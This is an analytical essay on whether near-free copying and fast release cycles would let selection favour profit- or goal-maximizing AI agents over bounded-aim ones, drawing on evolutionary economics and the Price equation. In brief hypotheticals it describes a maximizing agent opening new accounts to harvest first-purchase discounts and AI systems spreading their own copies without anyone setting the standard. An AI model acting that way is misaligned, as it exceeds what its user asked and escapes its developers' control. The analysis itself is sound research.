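# Cheap copying, fast release cycles and selection among AI agents

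## The claim and the conditions it needs

Economists have often compared competition between firms with natural selection among organisms. Profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones close, so the surviving firms eventually look as though someone had designed them to make money. Some versions of the argument even predict that only profit maximizers will remain, because any firm that makes less than it could must lose ground to them. Real firms fit the comparison poorly because they seldom reproduce, and when one firm does found another, the new firm need not resemble it.

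AI agents are programs, directed by a trained model, that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly at almost no cost. A popular model has many copies running at once. Developers also replace their models quickly, sometimes within weeks. Poor reproduction and slow turnover made the evolutionary prediction weak for firms, but they may not protect an AI agent with modest aims. Easy copying could also weaken the prediction, because it lets a developer spread any design it chooses, whether or not that design would have won an open contest.

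The prediction concerns two kinds of agent. A maximizer is an agent or firm that always takes the option it expects to yield the most of what it pursues. A bounded-aim design is an agent whose builders made it stop at a good enough result (economists call this a "satisficer") or limited how hard it pursues its goal. Suppose a traveller wants a flight to Lisbon. A maximizer whose goal is a cheap ticket compares every fare, waits when it expects a price to drop, opens new accounts to collect first-purchase discounts, and stops only when it expects no further step to save money. A bounded-aim agent books the first flight it finds under €200 with at most one stop. The traveller probably pays a little more with the bounded-aim agent, but it finishes in a minute and uses far less computing time. The definitions alone don't determine which kind of agent people would copy more.

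### Alchian and Friedman on firms

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) gave the argument for firms its classic form. Alchian doubted that "maximize profits" could guide anybody, because every action has a range of possible outcomes, the ranges overlap, and the action with the higher average may also carry a higher risk of heavy loss. He therefore looked at results instead of reasoning. Firms that realize positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still driving is on that road. An onlooker might credit these drivers with foresight, but they picked their road by chance and the drivers on the other roads ran out of petrol.

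In this account, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals to survive. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if every runner is loafing. A firm with modest aims can last indefinitely among similar firms, but it is in danger once a more profitable rival appears, even if that rival doesn't maximize profit either.

Survival does not prove merit either. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians form pairs, and each pair tosses coins once a second for eight hours a day until the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who met only those pairs, and did not know how many had started, might look for a trait that explained why they had lasted, when the only cause was chance.

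Three years later, Milton Friedman made the larger claim. His 1953 essay on method in economics proposed that economists treat firms as if they sought the highest expected return and knew their costs and demand in full. He compared this to predicting an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player does the mathematics. He defended the proposal partly by appeal to selection, arguing that firms whose habits happen to match what a maximizer would do prosper and expand, while others lose resources. The weak point is that a firm can do better than its rivals without coming close to the maximum. Wilson's *A Tale of Two Classics* classes Friedman's defence as "naive adaptationism", the fault of crediting a trait to selection without adequate proof, which the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had found in their own field. The economist Sidney Winter objected that Friedman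 had left out the mechanism that would carry success forward. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks extended selection reasoning to AI systems.

The difference between Friedman and Alchian matters in practice for AI agents. On Friedman's version, competition pushes any population towards maximizers. On Alchian's, bounded agents lose out only if one of their actual competitors does better by whatever standard determines survival among them.

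### Variation, inheritance and fitness

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) compares the standard formulations. The most cited one, from Lewontin, sets three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must vary in some trait. The trait must be at least partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Members with different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. A textbook by Mark Ridley adds reproduction as a separate condition and defines fitness as the average number of offspring an individual leaves, relative to the population average.

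The trait considered here is whether an AI agent's aims are bounded. Transmission is how fully a copy or successor keeps the traits of its source. Fitness is the number of copies a type leaves relative to the population average, so it differs from both quality and profit. An excellent agent has zero fitness if its developer withdraws it and builds nothing from it.

Godfrey-Smith reads the conditions broadly enough that much ordinary software development meets them. He thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, so a population in which people pick the winners still counts. New variants can be deliberate attempts at improvement rather than random changes, although selection may then explain less of the result. Inheritance does not have to meet a fixed standard of accuracy. Given the other conditions, it is enough that parent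 and offspring are more alike than two individuals picked at random from their generations. A company that trains several versions of an agent, drops the worst and builds the next batch from the best meets all of these requirements.

He also works through a case about speed. Every individual of type A splits into two after one day, and every individual of type B splits into two after two days. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, so a count of offspring per head shows no difference between the types. To find the difference one needs the factor λ by which each type multiplies per day, which solves

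1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x)

where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) the number of offspring at that age. For A the equation reduces to 1 = 2/λ, so λ is 2. For B it reduces to 1 = 2/λ², so λ is about 1.41. Ten days after an equal start, each original A has 1,024 descendants and each original B has 32, and A makes up 97% of the population. The growth gap, meaning the difference between the growth rates of two types, sets how fast one displaces the other.

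Fast release cycles do not by themselves enlarge a type's share. If each model is replaced by a single successor, then in the same equation m is 1 at the age of replacement and λ is 1, whether replacement happens every month or every ten years. Faster replacement speeds up selection only where some types leave more copies or successors than others.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, an American working in London on evolutionary theory, found an equation that separates selection from everything else that can change a population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it again in order to apply it to AI systems that write their own successors. In its compact form it reads

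change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, and w is fitness relative to the average. The first term is the covariance of the two, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. In the second term, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its copies, and E is an average over all parents, with more weight given to those with many copies. The biologist Steven Frank calls the two terms selection bias and transmission bias. Short accounts of the equation often omit the second term, which is safe only when copies match their parents.

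For example, a population might have 50 maximizers (z = 1) and 50 bounded agents (z = 0). In one round of copying, each maximizer leaves 1.2 copies on average and each bounded agent leaves 0.8, and these copies replace the originals. The new population has 60 maximizers and 40 bounded agents. The covariance is 0.1 and the transmission term is zero, so the maximizers' share rises by ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%.

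If the developer rewrites one in six of the maximizers' copies as bounded agents, selection is as strong as before, but ten of the 60 new maximizers become bounded. The transmission term is then −0.1, and the maximizers' share ends the round at its starting value.

| One round of copying | Selection term | Transmission term | Maximizers' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | +0.10 | 0 | 60% |
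| One in six maximizer copies rewritten | +0.10 | −0.10 | 50% |
| One in three rewritten | +0.10 | −0.20 | 40% |
| All agents maximizers from the start | 0 | 0 | 100%, as before |

The last row shows the case with no variation. If all the agents are identical, it makes no difference how many copies each one leaves, because the covariance of anything with a constant is zero.

The differences between the rows grow over repeated rounds. With exact copies, the ratio of maximizers to bounded agents grows by half each round, and after ten rounds the maximizers hold about 98% of the population. If the developer keeps rewriting one copy in six, their share stays at 50%, and it would return to 50% even from a start at 90%. Rewriting a third or more drives their share towards zero, even though an unaltered maximizer still leaves 50% more copies than a bounded agent. A developer can therefore keep bounded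 agents in the population without removing the maximizers' advantage, provided it corrects copies often enough to offset that advantage.

The trait z can also be fitness itself. If copies are exact, average fitness then rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, a result that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.00 to 1.04 with exact copies but stays at 1.00 when one copy in six is rewritten. Harris shows that self-designing systems can fall much further short of this result, because a successor may have little in common with its parent. In his simplest case, every program designs exactly one successor, and fitness can fall to zero along that line.

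He adds two assumptions to get the rise back: fitness has an upper limit, and every system has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that starts a line of descendants just like itself. Fitness then converges on the highest value the population can reach. Exact copying of weights looks like a natural way to satisfy the second assumption. But the theorem is about fitness, so it implies that selection favours maximizers only if they leave the most copies.

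### Yudkowsky's seven conditions and the one-step reply

The three textbook conditions are enough for some change to occur, but they leave open how much. That gap was the target of Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, was answering the claim that limited resources and competing actors who pass on their traits always produce selection pressure. He wanted to know how much pressure, and he concluded that evolution builds complex adaptations only if seven things hold:

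1. The entities replicate.
2. Their traits vary substantially.
3. Their rates of reproduction vary substantially.
4. Traits and reproduction stay correlated.
5. Traits pass on with high fidelity over a long line of descent.
6. New members often make up a significant part of the breeding population.
7. All this goes on through many iterations.

Firms compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off children, so they meet some of the conditions. In Yudkowsky's view they fail mainly on inheritance. Much of a firm's character comes from its leading people, who cannot be copied into a new firm. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over four generations at most, because the effects of earlier selection have been lost. DNA, by comparison, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. Firms have also had too few generations.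 Even if they copied themselves with digital accuracy, he reckoned, they would be at most ten generations into their history. Competition still removes incompetent firms. He compared this to the night sky, where long-burning stars are easier to find than short-lived ones, but no star passes its longevity on to another.

He estimates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population. This agrees with a standard approximation, 2 ln(N)/s, for an advantage s of 0.03 and a population N of 100,000. A new mutation with that advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all. A complex adaptation needs many genes in sequence, each useful only once the earlier ones are common, so ten generations of firms are far too few to produce one.

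The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in a comment under the post. He accepted that the seven conditions might be necessary for new complex structures, but pointed out that selection can have large effects without building any. In his example, designers give self-replicating nanobots a separate circuit that shuts replication off. A mutation breaks the circuit in one nanobot, and its descendants keep copying, so their numbers grow exponentially after a single step of selection. He also used an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which space colonizers use up shared resources as they spread. A type that was very rare at the start could come to dominate the frontier without becoming much more complex.

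Bostrom's point applies to bounded AI agents because eliminating them would require no new adaptation. Engineers have already built agents that push hard towards a goal and agents that stop early, so competition would only have to select between them. Yudkowsky's own account of firms allows for this, since he says that people supply the complicated designs and bankruptcy adds perhaps a handful of bits of selection. A handful is enough here, because one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Raising a type from half of a population to nearly all of it therefore takes about one bit, and raising it from 1% takes between six and seven.

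Selection also takes less time when a type starts out common. Most of the 768 generations are spent spreading from a single carrier and removing the last few rivals. A type that starts at half the population with the same 3% advantage reaches 95% in about 100 rounds. With the worked example's advantage of 1.2 to 0.8, it needs eight rounds, fewer than the ten generations Yudkowsky allowed for firms.

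The nanobot example assumes a direct link between the trait and copying. The mutant's defect is that it does not stop replicating, so the trait produces more copies by definition. A bounded aim does not limit copying in this way, since a developer can run an agent that stops searching at a €200 fare any number of times. Such an agent would die out only if maximizing led to more copies indirectly, through customers, revenue, test scores or the agent's own efforts to spread, and only if that advantage lasted for as many rounds as selection takes.

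Four questions follow for any population of AI systems:

1. Does success cause copying? An agent can please its users or earn money without anyone making more of it, and a developer can copy an agent widely for reasons that have little to do with its results. The selection term needs a link from how hard an agent pursues its goal to how many copies it leaves.

2. Does the relevant trait vary, and does it pass on? If every agent on the market is bounded, or every one a maximizer, competition has nothing to sort. If developers retrain each successor to a specification of their own, the transmission term can cancel the selection term, as it did with one copy in six.

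3. How much selection happens before the environment changes? The answer depends on the growth gap and on the number of rounds that fit in before new tasks, prices, rules or rival models alter which type does better. Eight rounds may be enough with a large gap, while a gap of 3% needs a hundred under steady conditions.

4. Who decides what to copy? In a breeder setting people choose which systems to copy and by what standard. Harris's model is of this kind, since humans in it allocate the computing resources, and such people may favour maximizers or bounded agents as they see fit. In an ecosystem setting the systems copy themselves and no one sets the standard of success, so a bounded agent survives only if it can hold its share against whatever else is spreading.

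## Evolutionary models of firms: growth out of profit and imitation of rivals

Firms do not have offspring, so anyone who applies selection to them has to explain how a successful firm's behaviour spreads. Economists have mostly used two explanations. One is growth, in which a profitable firm invests its profits and expands, so that its way of doing business covers more of the market. The other is imitation, in which rivals see that the firm is doing well and adopt its behaviour. Near-free copying of AI agents affects growth and imitation differently.

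### From profit to growth

Friedman wrote as if profit were enough to make profitable behaviour spread. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Winter (1964) asked what other conditions this requires. One is that profitable firms expand. If their owners prefer to take the money out, or like running a small business, high profits don't change market shares. Another is that the behaviour behind the profit persists. A bakery might pick its bread price every month by throwing dice. In May it happens on the most profitable price and earns enough to open a second shop. In June both shops throw the dice again, so the bakery's growth has not made the profitable price any more common.

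Thirty years later, Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) reviewed Winter's conditions and added that it is not obvious what counts as maximizing in an evolving market. The price that brings in the most money this year may attract a competitor next year, so two firms could both claim to maximize and still behave quite differently. By *Competition and Selection* (2008), Winter had come to regard "a firm must maximize profit to survive" as shorthand for a class of theorems about explicit models, all of which need strong assumptions to reach that conclusion.

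*An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) is the best-known attempt to make the persistence requirement concrete. It treats a firm as a bundle of routines, meaning its established ways of setting prices, hiring people or scheduling production. Routines play roughly the part that genes play in biology. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, so the staff can carry out a procedure that none of them could write down. This makes routines persistent but also hard to reproduce exactly in a second factory. When results disappoint, a firm searches for better routines, partly by trial and error, and this search plays the role of mutation.

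Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, examined the copying more closely, using a four-part test from the anthropologist Robert Aunger. Copying counts as replication if the source helps to cause the copy, the copy resembles the source in the relevant respects, the information that makes them alike comes from the source, and one thing becomes two. Habits pass this test, but they are copied indirectly. An apprentice watches what a master does, repeats it, and in time forms a habit of her own, which may rest on different workings in her brain. She may also pick up things he did for unrelated reasons. Hodgson and Knudsen contrast this with DNA and computer viruses, which copy themselves directly.

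A copied file of weights is much closer to the virus than to the apprentice, because nobody has to reconstruct the agent from its behaviour. Near-free copying therefore meets Winter's persistence requirement about as well as anything could, provided the developer doesn't retrain the agent.

Cheap copying does less to meet the requirement that profitable firms expand. Running a copy takes chips and electricity, and somebody has to want what it produces. A developer whose agent already serves every willing customer gains nothing from more copies, and any developer can choose to spend its revenue on something else. Cheap copying removes one cost of expansion, the main one for a bakery or a steelworks, but profit still leads to growth only if the developer decides to expand.

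### How long displacement takes

If both of Winter's requirements hold, it is possible to calculate how quickly one type replaces another. Let p be the maximizers' share of the population. Let maximizers grow at rate a and bounded agents at rate b, so that a − b is the growth gap. The share then follows the replicator equation, which for two types reads

dp/dt = (a − b) p (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is small when either type is rare, which is why the first and last stages of a takeover are slow. The odds, p/(1 − p), behave more simply, because they grow at the constant rate a − b. To go from 1% of the market to 99%, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99. That is a factor of 9,801, and its natural logarithm is 9.19, so

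time from 1% to 99% = 9.19 / (a − b)

Suppose maximizing firms grow at 8% a year and the others at 5%. The gap is then 0.03 a year, and the change takes about 306 years. Few industries keep the same products, laws and technology for nearly that long. With a gap of 3 a year, the change takes about three years.

A gap of 3 is very large, since it multiplies the odds by about 20 every year. Copying could produce such a gap if firms grow out of profit. Such a firm's growth rate is the share of its income that it reinvests, times its return on the money. If a new unit costs a hundredth as much and earns the same, the return rises a hundredfold for both types, and so does the difference between them. But copying may also raise both types' growth rates by the same amount. If maximizers grow at 308% a year and bounded agents at 305%, the market grows very fast, but the gap is still 0.03 and the change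 still takes 306 years. Bounded agents are as cheap to copy as maximizers, so fast copying does not guarantee fast displacement.

The formula also assumes that the gap never changes sign. When conditions vary, each period changes the logarithm of the maximizers' odds by that period's gap times its length, and the change is negative when the period favours bounded agents. If the two types start level, with a gap of 0.03 a year that changes sign every 20 years, the maximizers' share rises from 50% to about 65% after 20 years and is back at 50% after 40. If everything runs a hundred times faster, the gap is 3 a year and changes sign about every ten weeks. The maximizers gain nothing from the extra speed, because their share still rises to about 65% and then falls back to 50%.

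Speed helps maximizers if the environment changes more slowly than the population does, or if it favours them more than half the time. If the gap is 3 a year in either direction and maximizers are ahead 60% of the time, the gap averages 0.6 a year in their favour, and they need about 15 years to go from 1% to 99% of the population.

Slow adjustment and luck can both keep selection from favouring the stronger competitors, even when nothing outside the market changes. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, discusses an example of each. Carroll and Harrison modelled competition whose strength depends on how many organizations already exist. The population took a very long time to settle, and in many cases a weaker strategy survived because it had become established early. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens gave each firm a level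 of skill and some luck, which carried over from one period to the next and was occasionally enormous. Over time, the very best results increasingly came from luck, and selection could favour the less skilled firms.

### Prices that respond to selection

In one version of Nelson and Winter's model, profit-maximizing firms do take over. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, economists at Cornell, point out in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that this version holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology. Under those assumptions, the best way to run a firm stays the same however many firms adopt it. Blume and Easley had dropped both assumptions in their own work in 2002.

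In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Blume and Easley model an economy of workers, who sell inputs, and capitalists, who each own one firm. A firm buys inputs in one period and has goods to sell in the next. It can spend only what its owner has left in it, because there is no borrowing and nobody can invest in anyone else's firm. Doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output. Nothing is random, and everybody foresees prices correctly. A maximizing firm earns as much revenue as its budget allows, while other firms follow rules that may earn less.

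The first result supports Friedman. It concerns two owners who are equally patient, meaning that they value future consumption relative to present consumption in the same way. If the maximizer's revenue from any given budget is never lower than its rival's, and keeps exceeding it by at least some fixed proportion however far one looks ahead, the rival's share of all capital shrinks to nothing. An owner with a better return has more reason to reinvest, and the difference compounds. This holds even for firms in different industries, since only the rates of return matter.

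Patience can reverse the result. In the cases Blume and Easley work through, each owner reinvests a constant fraction of revenue, and more patient owners reinvest a larger fraction. Suppose a maximizing firm turns every pound into £1.10 and its owner reinvests 90% of it. The firm's capital shrinks by 1% each period. A less capable firm turns every pound into £1.05, but its owner reinvests 96%, so its capital grows by 0.8% each period. The second firm eventually displaces the first. Similarly, a developer that spends nearly all its income on running more copies of a modest agent could outgrow one that runs a more aggressive agent but pays out more of its income.

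A firm that is the only maker of some good also survives, whatever rule it follows. If it began to disappear, the price of its product would rise without limit and its returns would recover. This exception is important for bounded agents. An agent that does something no maximizer does, perhaps because customers want an assistant that stops when told, does not compete with maximizers.

The second result is harder to reconcile with Friedman's argument. Even where only maximizers remain, the market need not settle down, because a firm's success lowers the price of what it sells. Blume and Easley take two goods that people want together, much like left and right shoes. One firm makes mostly the first good and the other mostly the second. After a profitable period, the first firm reinvests and produces too much, and the price of its good collapses. Its capital falls, and the other firm overshoots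 in turn. These swings die out if buyers are reasonably willing to substitute one good for the other. With less substitution, the economy settles into a two-period cycle, and with less still, into four-period cycles and then chaos, with the first firm's share of capital moving between about a fifth and almost all.

In their next example, inefficient firms win. There are four firms, each of which turns one unit of input into some mixture of the two goods:

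| Firm | First good | Second good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Firms 3 and 4 waste inputs. Putting about 26% of a unit in firm 1 and 74% in firm 2 would produce 0.30 of the first good and 0.76 of the second, which beats firm 4. An efficient economy would use only firms 1 and 2. But when the goods are strongly complementary, the cycles drive out both efficient firms, and only firms 3 and 4 survive. A likely reason is that firms 3 and 4 make less lopsided mixtures of the goods, so price swings cost them less. In a related simulation, an entrepreneur brings firm 1's technology into an economy that contains only firms 3 and 4. The entrepreneur loses their capital even when they start with a third of the economy's total.

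The outcome would be the same even if firms 3 and 4 were boundedly rational and firms 1 and 2 were maximizers. This outcome does not contradict the first result, because no single firm has a consistently higher return than the survivors. If firms 1 and 2 merged, the combined firm would divide its capital sensibly between the two processes and drive the others out.

Near-free copying doesn't obviously dampen such cycles. In the model, a profitable firm overshoots because only its earnings limit how much it expands. Digital agents could expand this way more easily than factories. If developers run far more copies of whatever succeeded last month, the price of that work may fall before the copies have earned back their cost. The copying then changes the sign of the growth gap, and a shorter production period speeds up the cycle along with everything else.

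Outside money again makes the elimination of inefficient firms less certain. Friedman had acknowledged that an unprofitable business could survive on outside resources. Blume and Easley add a market in which capitalists can invest in any firm. If all investors forecast correctly, nobody funds an inefficient firm, so it never opens and selection has no inefficient firms to eliminate. If some investors forecast wrongly, an inefficient firm lasts as long as its backers have money, and competition does not necessarily ruin those backers.

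In one example, an investor with mistaken beliefs always puts 12.5% of his money into a process that yields only 80% as much as an available alternative. The other investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone were right, but the first investor's money shifts the actual prices, so she makes mistakes too. She ends up with all the wealth only if she starts with more than 99.94% of it. Blume and Easley chose her rule to produce this result, so the example shows that wasteful firms can survive on outside money indefinitely, but not how often they do.

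### Why profit maximizers go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, concluded the opposite of Friedman. In their model, after a long time, practically none of the surviving firms maximize profit.

In this model, a firm's earnings are random, with mean m and variance s per year, and they go into a stock of capital. The owner decides how much to take out and when. If the stock falls to zero, the firm is bankrupt. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of everything the owner takes out, with later payments discounted at the interest rate.

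Money left in the firm insures it against a run of losses, but the owner has to wait for it. Each extra pound of reserves adds less protection than the one before. At some level, called the barrier, one more pound in the firm is worth exactly as much to the owner as a pound taken out, so a profit-maximizing owner takes out everything above that level. Reserves therefore never grow past the barrier, and a long enough run of losses can wipe them out. Over unlimited time, such a run occurs with probability 1, so the firm eventually fails, and its expected lifetime is finite.

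Other policies can last forever. If the owner takes out a constant amount w each year, and w is less than average earnings, the reserves tend to grow. A firm that starts with capital y then has the following chance of never failing:

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

Suppose a firm earns £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million, and the interest rate is 5%. Dutta and Radner's formulas put the barrier at about £8.4 million, and a firm that starts there lasts about 121 years on average. If a second owner with the same business and starting capital takes out a steady £500,000 a year instead, the firm has about an 88% chance of never failing. But the second owner's payments are worth less than £10 million today, compared with £20 million for the first owner's.

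Investors will refuse the second owner if every project is equally productive and there are enough maximizing owners to absorb all the available money. But when projects differ, the market rate of return settles below what the best projects could pay. The owner of an unusually good project can offer investors that rate and use the surplus to build up reserves. Dutta and Radner then let a new group of firms enter every period. Firms that will never fail accumulate, while the number of profit maximizers levels off because they go bankrupt about as fast as new ones arrive, so the maximizers' share of the market tends to zero.

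As a prediction about an actual market, this has the same weakness as the 306 years above, because a firm with an expected life of 121 years is doing well by any ordinary standard. Faster business could shorten that life or greatly lengthen it. If earnings, risks and the interest rate all run a hundred times faster, the maximizing firm lasts about 15 months. But if the interest rate stays at 5% while the business speeds up, the owner loses much less by waiting, so the barrier rises to about £28 million and the expected life to about 20,000 years. Even in a model where maximizers are certain to fail, then, fast turnover helps bounded rivals only if owners become correspondingly more impatient.

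The two models disagree partly because Blume and Easley, as they acknowledge, leave out random losses, so a bad year never puts the firm with the best return out of business. Another reason is that Blume and Easley's firms can double in size without becoming less productive, while Dutta and Radner's firms have diminishing returns, so their owners eventually find further growth not worthwhile.

The two pairs also mean different things by profit. Blume and Easley's maximizer makes the most of its current budget, and how much the owner saves is a separate matter. Dutta and Radner define profit as the payments to the owner, so maximizing it includes a decision to stop growing. They note that Nelson and Winter used "profit" for earnings, and that a fully rational version of that model would have to select for maximizers. This is a specific case of Hodgson's difficulty. Of two maximizing AI agents,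 one that maximized the money under its own control would keep growing, while one that maximized payments to its owner would hold its reserves down and might fail.

Random results also change what it takes to grow fastest. Blume and Easley conjecture that under uncertainty their market would favour the firms with the highest expected logarithm of revenue, which are not always the firms with the highest expected revenue. For example, an aggressive agent that either doubles its budget or loses 60% of it each round, with equal chances, gains 20% a round on average. But one good round and one bad round leave it with 80% of what it had, and ten of each leave it with about 11%. A cautious agent that gains 5% every round has 2.65 times its starting budget after the same 20 rounds, even though its expected return is lower.

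Pooling money across many copies would rescue the aggressive agent if the copies' results were independent, because the total would then grow at close to the average of 20%. Exact copying passes on a risky trait more reliably, but identical copies in the same market are likely to make the same mistake on the same day, so pooling helps them much less.

Dutta and Radner's paper is especially useful for AI agents because it considers replication directly. Their result requires that nobody can replicate the most productive firm instantly and without limit. If rivals can copy the best technology only after a delay, projects differ during that delay, some owners have a surplus to spend on safety, and the result still holds. A shorter delay reduces this surplus but doesn't eliminate it. The selection argument holds only if the delay is zero, because then no investor would put money into a firm that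 did not maximize profit.

When anyone may download an AI system's weights, rivals can copy that one ingredient of a productive firm with almost no delay. Customers, data, hardware and reputation take longer to reproduce. A developer that keeps its weights private can make as many copies as it likes, while its rivals cannot make any. In this model, that kind of advantage allows an owner to do something other than maximize.

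Even instant replication keeps funding from owners who don't maximize profit only if starting a firm has a sunk cost, one the owner cannot get back. Dutta and Radner show that without a sunk cost, firms earn their best return per pound on a vanishingly small amount of capital. They therefore cannot absorb the money on offer at that rate, so the market rate falls below it and owners who don't maximize profit can get funding again. The sunk cost is large when an investor funds a developer, which has to train a model, and very small when the investor funds another copy of an existing model.

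### Copying whoever did best

Imitation can spread a behaviour without any firm growing. It also makes success relative, because imitators copy whichever firm does best, even if that firm could have done better.

Schaffer (1989) showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power, meaning one large enough to move the price, can give up some profit in a way that costs its competitors even more. The firm is then less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors. Schaffer called this behaviour spiteful.

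A market with only two firms can illustrate this. Both sell the same good, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 120 minus the total amount they sell.

| First firm sells | Second firm sells | Price | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 1,200 | 800 |
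| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 900 | 1,800 |

When both firms sell 40, each maximizes its profit given what the other sells, which economists call the Cournot outcome. A firm that sells q against a rival's 40 earns q(80 − q), which is highest at q = 40. If the first firm moves to 60, its profit drops from 1,600 to 1,200, but the second firm's profit drops further, to 800. If the second firm looks only at who is ahead, it concludes that 60 is the better choice and copies it. The price then falls to zero, and neither firm earns anything.

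The same process eliminates the restrained choice. If both firms sell only 30, each earns 1,800, which maximizes their combined profit. If one firm moves to 40, it earns 2,000 and its rival earns 1,500, so the rival copies it. Imitation then eliminates the profit-maximizing choice of 40 as well.

Nothing reverses this, because both firms sell at the same price, so the one that sells more always earns more while the price is above zero. When each sells 60, neither earns anything. If one cuts its sales to 30, the price rises to 30 and it earns 900, but its rival, still selling 60, earns 1,800, so nobody copies the cut. In general, a firm that sells q against a rival selling 60 earns (60 − q)² less than its rival, so no alternative can get ahead. *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot* (2025) proves that such an unbeatable output exists, is unique, and equals half the total output at which profit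 is zero, which here makes it 60. In that paper, the two firms are units in a contest meant to encourage profit, but the winning strategy eliminates it, a result the paper calls Schaffer's paradox.

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the idea to many rounds. His firms copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the previous round, and occasionally choose an output at random. They calculate nothing, yet in the long run they spend nearly all their time at the output where price equals cost. This is the Walrasian outcome, which textbooks expect from perfect competition among price-taking firms. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, generalized the result to a wider class of games, including contests over a prize and the use of a common resource such as a fishery.

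*Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) proves that imitation need not lead firms to the Walrasian outcome if their costs differ even slightly. Any outcome in which all firms choose the same output then recurs some of the time, however long the process runs. In the paper's laboratory experiments, the Walrasian outcome still predicted people's behavior well. The experiments are evidence that competitors can drive one another's profits away, but weaker evidence that imitation is the reason, because the theory predicted something else for unequal costs.

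In *Imitation Dynamics in Oligopoly Games with Heterogeneous Players*, Lindeman and Ochea model firms that switch between copying rivals and calculating the best reply to the previous round. Whether the market stays stable depends on which rule costs less to use and on how strongly firms favour the rule that performs better. For AI agents, this cost includes computing time, so the cheaper rule may have an advantage unrelated to its success in the market.

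The effect also fades as the number of firms grows. With two firms, the profit-maximizing output is 40 each and the imitation outcome is 60 each. With twenty firms, they are about 5.7 and 6. Spite gives a firm an advantage only when there are few enough firms that one can noticeably hurt the others. A million copies of an agent may not count as many firms, because one developer may set the behaviour of all of them, and they would then affect the price as a single large seller would.

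An agent that sells 60 units need not be a maximizer. A fixed instruction to sell 60 would produce the same behaviour, and a design that simply follows such a rule might count as bounded. Imitation selects for behaviour, and in this market it selects the behaviour that puts an agent ahead of its rivals. An agent that did maximize would be maximizing its lead over the others, which leaves its owner worse off than maximizing profit would.

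Reproducing an agent's conduct is harder than what Vega-Redondo's firms do, which is copy one number that everyone can see. If the agent's developer has published the weights, a rival can run an exact copy, which is a descendant of the original rather than an imitation. If the weights are private, the rival can train its own agent on the other's visible behaviour, but that agent will make errors, as an apprentice does. Easy copying then helps only after the rival's agent has learned the behaviour, when the rival can put the imitation into all its running copies at once.

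The trouble here comes from what people compare, though, and copying does not determine that. If one developer runs both agents in the example and keeps replacing the worse earner with a copy of the better one, the developer's total income goes from 3,200 to 2,000 and then to zero. A developer who watched the total would stop after the first step and go back to 40, or to 30. In a breeder setting, then, it matters whether people rank agents against each other or look at the group's total income.

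### Which conditions near-free copying meets

The models disagree about who survives, but most of the disagreement comes from conditions that have little to do with reproduction. Taking each condition under which maximizers would displace bounded agents:

| Condition | Effect of near-free copying |
|---|---|
| The behaviour that earned the profit persists | Meets it, as long as developers copy the weights unchanged |
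| Profit leads to expansion | Lowers the cost; demand, hardware and the owner's decision remain |
| Maximizers' returns stay at least as high as their rivals' | Leaves it untouched, and may upset it by making prices swing |
| Owners of both types reinvest equally | Leaves it untouched |
| Rivals can replicate the best firm instantly | Comes close for published weights; private weights still block it |
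| A run of losses does not end the firm | Leaves it untouched; identical copies may fail together |
| Success means own profit, not a lead over rivals | Leaves it untouched |

The conditions that copying meets mostly concern how faithfully and how fast a successful type can spread, while those it leaves unchanged largely determine which type succeeds. If maximizers have a steady advantage in returns, and developers turn returns into copies, the three-year figure is closer to the truth for AI agents than the 306-year one. If bounded agents have the advantage, because they waste less computing time or lose fewer customers, maximizers disappear just as quickly under the same equation.

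## Copies of one tested mind: Shulman's emulation argument

If every agent in a population is an exact copy of one design, selection has no differences to act on, however fast the copies multiply. A developer could choose a bounded design, copy it a million times and expect the millionth copy to be as bounded as the first. The fullest arguments for this concern two technologies that do not exist yet, self-replicating microscopic machines and human minds running as software.

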